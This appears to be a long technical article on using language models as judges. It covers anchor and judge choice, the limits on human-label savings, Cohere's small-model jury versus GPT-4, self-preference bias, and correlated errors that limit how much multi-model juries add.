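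When the judges compared every pair of models without an anchor, their Kendall's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.33 for Qwen3 8B to 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. The larger judge did better within each family, but not always across families. Qwen3 235B scored 0.43, below the smaller GPT-OSS-120B and barely above GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 0.42.

The gap of 0.18 between the best and worst judge corresponds to about 21 of the 231 pairs of models. Depending on the judge, the gap between its best and worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31. Qwen3 8B with its best anchor (0.41) came closer to the human ranking than GPT-OSS-120B with its worst (0.37).

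Comparing those gaps somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the highest and lowest of 22 values tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of five. The standard deviation, a fairer measure, was about 0.07 across the five judges and 0.06 across the anchors when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, so the choice of judge and the choice of anchor mattered about equally.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst anchor (the model that all the others are compared with) was o3, the strongest of the 22 models. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of the other models was better. A model from the middle of the range works better as an anchor. The most capable model can therefore be a reasonable first choice of judge but a poor anchor in the same benchmark.

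### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

The theoretical case for a strong judge is that it can save human labels. Correcting a judge's pass rate, as described earlier, can take fewer labels than measuring the rate from labels alone. But in their 2025 paper *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

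The limit assumes that each output is either right or wrong, the human labels are correct, and people label a random sample. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's outputs are. The limit applies no matter how many outputs the judge grades.

An example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. The judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all right answers that it fails. Every answer it passes is then right, and half of those it fails are wrong.

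The team now needs human labels only for the 200 failed answers. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. With the judge, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fifth of answers that failed and zero for the rest, or 0.05 on average. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so the team needs 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%, of the labels it needed before.

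That is the best case. If the judge instead wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly fails 50, the team needs 80% as many labels. If all its mistakes are wrong passes, it passes everything and saves no labels. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the share of labels needed in the best case approaches 50% but never goes below it, because the judge always makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found even smaller savings in their experiments.

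The limit can apply to an ordinary product as well as to a frontier model. The judge from the first section has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.85. When 60% of a product's outputs are good, the judge's verdicts are right much more often than the outputs are, and using it saves 56% of the human labels. If the product improves until 95% of its outputs are good, the same judge is right just under 90% of the time. The limit now applies because the product's failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes, and the saving falls to 23%.

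This is a good reason to use a strong judge, and it matters more as the systems under test improve. For the newest models, though, no judge may be clearly better. The judge's accuracy at grading also matters, and it can be much higher than its accuracy at answering. Haiku 4.5 could check answers to Humanity's Last Exam against a key far more reliably than it could have answered the questions. Giving the judge a reference answer may therefore help more than replacing it with a stronger model. A team can also avoid the limit by not labelling at random. If the judge's passes are nearly all correct, having people label more of its fails gives a more precise estimate for the same effort.

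### Older judges and newer models

A judge can still give useful information about a model more capable than itself. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by having judges compare two correct solutions to the same easy task and pick the one from the more capable model. One solution came from an older model of known capability and the other from a model released in the following half-year. The study used these choices to predict how the newer model would do on harder tasks, so it checked the judges against measured capability, not human labels.

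The candidate judges were the three most capable older models. The choice among them made little difference, and a panel did little better than one well-chosen judge. Predictions of the new models' capability had an average squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as capable as the average older one. The error didn't grow as the capability gap between the new and older models widened. Since all three candidates were strong, the result supports choosing among the top few models on price, but it doesn't show that a weak judge would have done as well.

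The judges didn't necessarily check the solutions carefully. In one physics example, the judge chose the more capable model's solution in both presentation orders and praised its rigour, but missed the derivation's false claim that two squared values sum to 1, when they sum to 2. Recognising a capable model's work is easier than finding its mistakes, and most teams need a judge to find mistakes.

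The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 6.20 for five of these models and 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37. A judge that has agreed with people for months therefore needs new human labels when the systems it grades start to work differently, even if it is still one of the most capable models.

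## Cohere's jury of three small models against GPT-4

The proposal to replace one strong judge with a jury became popular in 2024, when Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere reported that a jury of three small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did and cost much less. GPT-4 was then the usual choice of judge. The models are now long out of date, but the results still show how much a comparison between a jury and a single judge depends on the prompt.

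### The jury and its six tests

The jury consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each graded every answer separately. Verga and colleagues used the majority vote for verdicts of correct or incorrect, but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

Five of the six tests used questions with a reference answer. In three of them (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), the models under test answered from ten Wikipedia passages. In the other two, a second HotpotQA set and Bamboogle, they were agents that could search several times. Cohere's professional annotators, who included novelists, copy editors and journalists, decided whether each answer contained the reference answer. They labelled between 316 and 784 answers per set. Three annotators labelled each answer in Natural Questions and the first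 HotpotQA set, and one labelled each answer in the rest.

The sixth test, Arena Hard, used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each model's answer with one from an older GPT-4, and Verga and colleagues checked the resulting ranking of nine models against the public leaderboard.

The table shows kappa with the human labels for the question sets and Kendall's tau for Arena Hard. The text search only checks whether the answer contains the reference string.

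| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | HotpotQA (agents) | Bamboogle (agents) | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.730 |
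| Jury | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.778 |

The jury clearly beat GPT-4 on the first three sets, by 0.136, 0.065 and 0.037. It led its own best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions (four or five answers out of 688) and 0.004 on TriviaQA (at most about one out of 316), and trailed that member by 0.006 on HotpotQA (about two out of 784). It also came just behind its best member on both agent sets. Later juries have often failed to beat their best member too.

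The jury was consistent, coming first or second on all five question sets, whereas the best single member was Haiku on three and Command R on the other two. The jury's average kappa was 0.861, compared with 0.853 for Haiku and 0.818 for GPT-3.5. The jury would therefore have helped mainly a team that had no labels to show that Haiku was a better judge than GPT-3.5.

On Arena Hard, the jury beat all its members. It put 32 of 36 pairs of models in the right order and GPT-4 put 30, but a difference of two pairs is not much evidence that the jury is the better judge.

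### How much of the lead came from GPT-4's prompt

GPT-4 was the most capable judge in the test, yet it did worse than a text search on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge instead of only matching each answer to a reference.

One of the worked examples in their prompt shows how this could happen. The question is who played John Connor in the original *Terminator*, and the answer being graded is that the character never appears on screen in that film, which is true. But the reference answer is Edward Furlong, who played him in the sequel, so the example labels the true answer "incorrect". A judge model with accurate information about the film may well label it "correct".

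Verga and colleagues then tried six prompts for GPT-4 on Natural Questions:

| Prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Instruction without examples | 0.518 |
| Examples laid out as chat turns | 0.561 |
| Examples without the instruction | 0.594 |
| Standard prompt, with instruction and examples | 0.627 |
| Standard prompt, with the instruction in a separate system message | 0.637 |
| New instruction not to overthink | 0.725 |

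The last prompt told GPT-4 to ignore whether an answer was true and check only whether it contained the content of the reference. The new wording accounted for about 0.07 of the improvement, and smaller changes to the layout accounted for the rest.

With this prompt, GPT-4 trailed the jury on Natural Questions by 0.038 instead of 0.136, so about 70% of the jury's original lead there came from GPT-4's poor prompt. Verga and colleagues didn't report results with the improved prompt for the other two sets. On HotpotQA, an improvement of 0.04 would have put GPT-4 ahead.

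The choice of prompts also confounds the remaining lead of 0.038. To choose the standard prompt, Verga and colleagues tried versions with 8, 10 and 16 examples and kept the one with the best average agreement across all the judges. Three of the four judges were jury members, so this favoured the jury. But GPT-4 had an advantage too, because it now had a prompt written for it while the jury members still shared one.

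Running every judge on GPT-4's new prompt reversed the result:

| Judge | Standard prompt | GPT-4's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.687 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.509 |
| Jury | 0.763 | 0.699 |

The jury now lost to GPT-4, mostly because GPT-3.5 had become a very poor judge. Haiku, a single small model, beat GPT-4 with both prompts, so its advantage on this task is a more robust finding than the jury's.

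A jury of three takes more work to set up than a single judge, since a prompt that helps one member can ruin another's judgments. GPT-4's main problem here was that the prompt left out a rule, and adding a few sentences fixed it.

### The cost of three small judges

In 2024, running all three jury members cost $1.25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Judging 10,000 answers, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a one-word verdict, would cost about $25 with the jury and $200 with GPT-4 Turbo.

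Those prices are long out of date, and so is the claim that a jury costs seven or eight times less. A jury is still cheaper when its members together cost less per verdict than the strong judge. A team should measure this on its own prompts, because long reasoning from a small model can cancel much of the saving.

But the argument is even stronger for a single small judge than for a jury. Haiku alone cost less than the three members together, and its kappa was never more than 0.022 below the jury's on any question set. A team needs some benefit besides price to justify paying for the other two members.

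### Self-preference

Verga and colleagues proposed a jury mainly to reduce self-preference. If its members come from different companies, each one's bias towards its own model family affects only part of the vote.

The paper's evidence for this is suggestive but limited. On Bamboogle, each jury member graded its own answers more generously, relative to the human labels, than any other judge did. On Arena Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users ranked it fourth. The jury's errors also varied less across the systems it graded, which helps when ranking them. On the agent sets, its error in a system's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge whose errors varied most.

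Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, in a separate test, which was its own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. After being trained to do this on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 succeeded more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same trend, which suggests that the link wasn't a side effect of training on recognition.

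Other researchers dispute that models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether single texts were theirs, and they hardly ever answered yes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the question as contested. Part of the disagreement may come from whether models are shown one text or two. Panickssery and colleagues also found recognition harder with one text, and GPT-4 very rarely identified a single text as its own.

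For a team choosing a judge, whether the judge favors a familiar style probably matters more than whether it recognizes the author. It may favor the style without identifying the author, and then hiding the authors' names won't help.

### Favouritism or ordinary mistakes?

A model that writes the best answers should prefer its own, so a high rate of self-preference doesn't prove bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, coding and factual questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. On a set of 500 maths problems, they looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the test, chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true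 because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one.

The 86% may overstate favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong will probably also misjudge other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred that answer too. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

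The bias reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick the worse of two summaries if they had written it themselves. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so these results depend on another judge.

Larger models kept more of their self-preference after the control was applied. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the excess was 3 points for the 3B version of Qwen2.5, 10 for the 7B, 13 for the 14B, 17 for the 32B and 19 for the 72B. The 72B figure comes from only 50 questions because the larger models made few mistakes, but the trend is a reason to check strong judges for self-preference too.

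### Self-preference in current models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. To cancel out the quality of the answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

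All eight judges ranked themselves higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Removing the rubric made almost no difference, and revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports that labels had little effect. Telling Mythos Preview that Claude had written a transcript raised the rating it gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

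Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by physicians, so the comparison shows only that each judge rated its own answers more favourably than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol could have judged some of its own answers correctly when the other seven judges did not.

Two other studies compared judges with something more reliable than other judges' opinions. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open models and found that judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave it 3 to 8 points more support than judges from other families did. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same pairs did not reduce the effect. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the judge found the text, which fits the idea that judges favor a familiar style.

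Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges predict whether code would pass each of a set of tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but on tests the code failed, it was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. A majority vote of five models from different families cut that ratio to about 4. Since four of the five votes came from other families, GPT-5's mistakes were probably also harder to spot.

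Not all models have this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but almost none in weaker Claude models, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers and their own against a rubric. Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet gave its own 0.864 and Luna's 0.861. These gaps are too small to be evidence of much favouritism.

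### What a mixed jury does about it

A mixed jury reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If eight judges each rank eight answers and the jury averages the ranks, the 2.94-place bonus that GPT-5.6 Sol gives its own answer shrinks to 0.37 places. In a jury of three that includes Sol, it would be almost a full place.

How much a jury dilutes bias also depends on its members. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the members altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a jury balanced across the four families. Two members from the same company can therefore bring back some of the bias.

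### When a model may judge its own outputs

Husain and Shankar think using the same model for the product and the judge is usually fine. They argue that the judge does a different task from the product, and that its agreement with people is what matters. They recommend another model only if the judge doesn't reach high true positive and true negative rates on held-out labels, since adding a new provider can take real effort.

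This is a good answer for a team that checks one product with narrow pass-or-fail questions. Suppose the store's chatbot and its judge use the same model, and the judge catches 85% of the replies that people labelled bad. Any bad replies it passes because its own model wrote them are already counted in the 15% it misses. The team can decide whether 85% is good enough without knowing why the judge missed the rest.

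The labelled replies have to come from the product's current model, and enough of them have to be bad to measure the TNR well. Asking narrow questions doesn't guarantee that a judge won't favor its own output, as GPT-5's verdicts on its own code show. However, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with separate criteria than in pairwise comparisons.

The reply no longer holds when the team uses the judge to compare its product with a version built on a rival's model. If the judge misses more of its own model's bad answers than of the rival's, it can rank the wrong version first. The team can't detect this from labels on the existing product, so it needs human labels for both versions, as in any comparison of systems. If it can't get them, the easiest precaution is to use a judge from a third model family. If every available family is among the systems being compared, a mixed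 jury is a reasonable precaution.

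## Why nine judges gave about as much information as two

A jury of models from several companies can dilute a bias that only one model has, but it does little to correct a mistake that most of them make, because the majority then votes for the mistake. How much a jury improves on a single judge therefore depends on how often its members are wrong about the same outputs and on how much better its best member is than the rest.

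### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, as long as the number stays odd to avoid ties. With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right.

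If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of nine such judges is right 98.0% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, which is less often than a single judge.

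Independence is the hard assumption to satisfy. Running each judge separately, so that none sees another's verdict, doesn't guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same way of looking at a problem. Judge models have common causes too, since they learn from overlapping text and, in a jury, usually share a rubric.

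Suppose 75% of outputs are ordinary and each judge is right about 95% of them. The other 25% are misleading, perhaps because they are fluent but wrong, and each judge is right about only 35% of them. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the jury now does much worse:

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, with misleading outputs |
|---|---|---|
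| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 79.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75.0% |

Three judges score a point and a half higher than one judge, while nine do slightly worse than one. A very large jury gets every ordinary output right but every misleading one wrong.

The example also shows why Condorcet's two assumptions, that judges err independently and that they are right more often than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. The judges satisfy only the first assumption on the misleading outputs, and only the second across all the outputs.

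### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two judges' errors measures how much those errors overlap. It is calculated from their verdicts on the same outputs, with each wrong verdict marked 1 and each right one 0. The correlation is 0 if the judges share only as many errors as chance would give, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same outputs. Two judges that are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 outputs would share 40 errors by chance, but about 102 if the correlation is 0.39.

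The average correlation over all pairs of judges gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. The variance in the share of judges that are wrong about an output falls in proportion to 1/k when the judges are independent, and more slowly when they are correlated. n_eff is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. In the earlier example, the same formula gives about 33 unrelated outputs for 100 repeated attempts.

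For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the formula gives n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1 divided by the mean correlation, or about 2.6, so any number of judges with this correlation would give less information than three independent votes.

n_eff measures variation, and it doesn't directly predict accuracy. In the example with misleading outputs, the mean correlation is 0.42 and nine judges have an n_eff of about 2.1, yet they are slightly less accurate than one.

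### Nine judges on four datasets

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

Three of the four datasets test inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In AlphaNLI, it reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. These tasks don't involve grading AI outputs, but their human labels are unusually good. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020)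 collected 100 labels for every item. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common human label as correct.

The fourth dataset, RewardBench, is closer to a judge's usual work. The judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and each of the 1,000 pairs has a fixed correct choice.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of nine, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
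| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

The jury tied with its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other three datasets. On MNLI, the jury beat its average member, which was right only 67.5% of the time.

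To predict how accurate the juries would be if their judges erred independently, Kohli split the items in each inference dataset into thirds by how much people disagreed about them. Within each third, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer, then simulated judges who voted independently with the same error rates. The simulated juries were more accurate than the real ones by 7.6 to 22.0 points on the inference datasets and by 6.8 points on RewardBench.

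Differences in n_eff between datasets don't explain where the jury did best. The jury had more effective votes on SNLI than on MNLI, but it scored 6.5 points below its best member on SNLI and tied on MNLI. A jury with one outstanding member can have the same n_eff as a jury with nine equally good members, but its weaker members can outvote the strong one.

Most of the gain in effective votes came from the first few judges. Averaged over all possible groups of each size on MNLI, two judges gave 1.45 effective votes (n_eff), three gave 1.69, five gave 1.96 and nine gave 2.18. Going from three judges to nine added only about half an effective vote. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges on the same three inference tasks.

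Kohli suggests treating a jury with caution if n_eff is less than half the number of judges. This cutoff isn't very useful, because whether a jury passes depends so much on its size. With a mean correlation of 0.39, three judges pass and nine fail, although the nine carry more information.

### When all nine judges agree

On MNLI, the nine judges' unanimous labels were wrong much more often than they would be if the judges made errors independently. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong, but they didn't all choose the same wrong label.

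Agreement among the judges still carried some information. The jury was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest, so a team could reasonably send split votes to a person first. But it would still need to check the unanimous ones, because all nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also warns that methods that combine votes as if the judges were independent can give wrong answers with high confidence.

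Some of the 51 items that every judge got wrong had no clear right answer. On 22 of them, fewer than half the people chose the label that counted as correct. On average, about 35% of people chose the same wrong label as the judges. But on the other 29, at least half the people chose the correct label.

### Step-by-step reasoning and mixed families

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made the jury worse. On MNLI, the mean correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, n_eff fell to 1.94, and accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. That may be right, but reasoning could also have led the judges to read the sentences more strictly than people do, so that they all disagreed with people in the same way. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed n_eff.

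Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. On MNLI, pairs of judges from the same family had a mean correlation of 0.436, compared with 0.389 for pairs from different families. This difference of 0.047 is a rough estimate because the jury contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. On RewardBench, the difference was 0.109.

The three most correlated pairs of judges on MNLI each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), Claude and GPT-4o (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The least correlated pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout (0.161). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven had an n_eff of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. Company names are a poor guide to which judges make different errors, so a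 team that wants such judges has to measure their errors.

### How well Kohli's results hold up

One objection is that the items were unusually ambiguous. Nie and colleagues chose their SNLI and MNLI items because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. These items make up about 15% of each dataset's development set. When people split almost evenly, a judge can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer, and several judges may give that same answer.

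Kohli has good replies about the correlation. The AlphaNLI items came from the whole development set, with no selection for disagreement, and n_eff was still only 2.48. It was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff was 2.67, which corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.30.

People's own labels are a further check. Kohli drew ten human labels per item from the 100 and scored them in the same way as the judges' labels. The ten had an n_eff of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, which corresponds to mean correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. So some items do trip up people and models alike, but the models share far more errors than people do. (The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.)

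The objection applies more strongly to the accuracy figures. A jury that is right 72% of the time on items chosen because people disagreed about them might do much better on ordinary ones. The 22-point gap between this jury and a simulated jury of independent judges is also hard to interpret, because the simulated jury is right on 94% of labels that people found hard to agree on. The gap shows how much accuracy is lost to shared errors compared with an ideal, but no team can get nine judges with independent errors.

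The prompts are a bigger problem. Nie and colleagues told their annotators to choose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither", gave them examples, and corrected them during a training phase. Kohli's judges were only told to reply with "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and were given no definitions of these labels. On about half of the items that every judge got wrong, the judges overused "contradiction". A judge told to reserve that label for statements that are definitely incorrect might have avoided some of these errors.

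Kohli defends the wording, arguing that models know these terms from their training data and that unfamiliar labels could add variation. The reworded prompts also gave almost the same n_eff. But none of them was revised against human labels, which a team would do before relying on a judge. In Cohere's experiment, a few added sentences removed most of GPT-4's deficit, so one missing rule can cause many errors. If all nine judges lack the same rule, those errors will be correlated.

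This objection therefore holds for the three inference datasets. It's less serious for RewardBench, where the judges used the benchmark's standard prompt and the jury was right 92.7% of the time. The judges' errors were still highly correlated there. Better instructions would probably make a jury more accurate, but it isn't clear that they would make its remaining errors more independent.

The judges may also have learned labels that later turned out to be unpopular. In one SNLI item, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of 100 later annotators chose neutral. The most common label changed on about 32% of the selected MNLI items, 25% of the SNLI items and 11% of the AlphaNLI items. These datasets have been public for years, so models trained on the original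 labels could all give the old answer on these items. Checking how often the judges' shared errors match the old labels would show how much this matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because RewardBench uses different labels.

Kohli also chose the best single judge with the same labels that measured its accuracy, which favours that judge over the jury. With 1,000 items, if all nine judges were equally good, the top one would look better than it was by less than two points. Correcting for this could turn the tie on MNLI into a small win for the jury, but it wouldn't erase the best judge's leads of 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points on the other datasets.

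Kohli acknowledges that a team needs human labels to find the best judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, was the best on MNLI. A team that picked Claude for its reputation would have done better than the jury on the first two datasets but almost four points worse on MNLI, where Claude was right only 68.3% of the time.

Verga and colleagues at Cohere scored each member of their jury separately, and the jury did about as well as its best member, a better result than Kohli's jury achieved. Cohere's three judges were closer to one another in quality than Kohli's on most tests, which may explain part of the difference. Kohli wrongly reports that Cohere compared its jury only with the average individual judge, and concludes from this that the two studies don't conflict.

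### Why better models may not make better juries

Replacing the nine judges with newer ones might not reduce the correlation, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where random choices would give 33%. For 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

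Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models' errors more alike. On HELM, the rate of matching errors rose by 2 points if the models came from the same company, and by about 13 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, compared with 7 for the same company and 8 for the same base architecture.

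Models from different companies can also behave nearly identically. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain the trend. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" may be correct answers scored as wrong. Good models would then agree on these answers because the answers are right. The same problem affects any team that measures its judges' errors against a single expert's labels. When the expert makes a mistake, every judge that gave the correct verdict is marked wrong, which inflates the measured correlation between the judges' errors.

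It probably also affected a third test by Kim and colleagues, which is closer to a judge's work. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated a sample of the pairs by hand. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the hand ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Every model was compared with the same hand ratings, so any quirk in those ratings counted as an error the models shared.

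*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. Like kappa, the measure corrects for chance agreement, but it also accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that accurate models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend. They warn that this trend could undermine juries.

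One study found that judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, even outside their own family. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate. A jury drawn from several companies may therefore still favour a system that resembles most of its members.

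Neither study covers models released after early 2025, and both rely mainly on multiple-choice questions. Their results suggest that juries are unlikely to improve automatically as models do, but they don't show how correlated today's judges are on a particular rubric.

### Sixteen votes on which web page would win

Asking one model several times is cheaper than assembling a jury, but it seems to add very little information. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), models looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to some of a site's visitors. Each model voted at least 16 times on each test, with the order of the screenshots varied. Sixteen votes gave only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes (the n_eff).

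This figure resembles Kohli's, but it is calculated from the correlation between votes, not between their errors, and all 16 votes came from one model with one prompt. A perfect judge would vote the same way every time and have an n_eff of 1. A low n_eff therefore shows that repeating the question adds little, but not that the votes are wrong.

Other results in the study do show shared mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes. On the 34 tests where each model's own votes were unanimous, the two models always picked the same page. Mixing their votes did about as well as using one model alone, but both came from Google, so the mixture wasn't very diverse.

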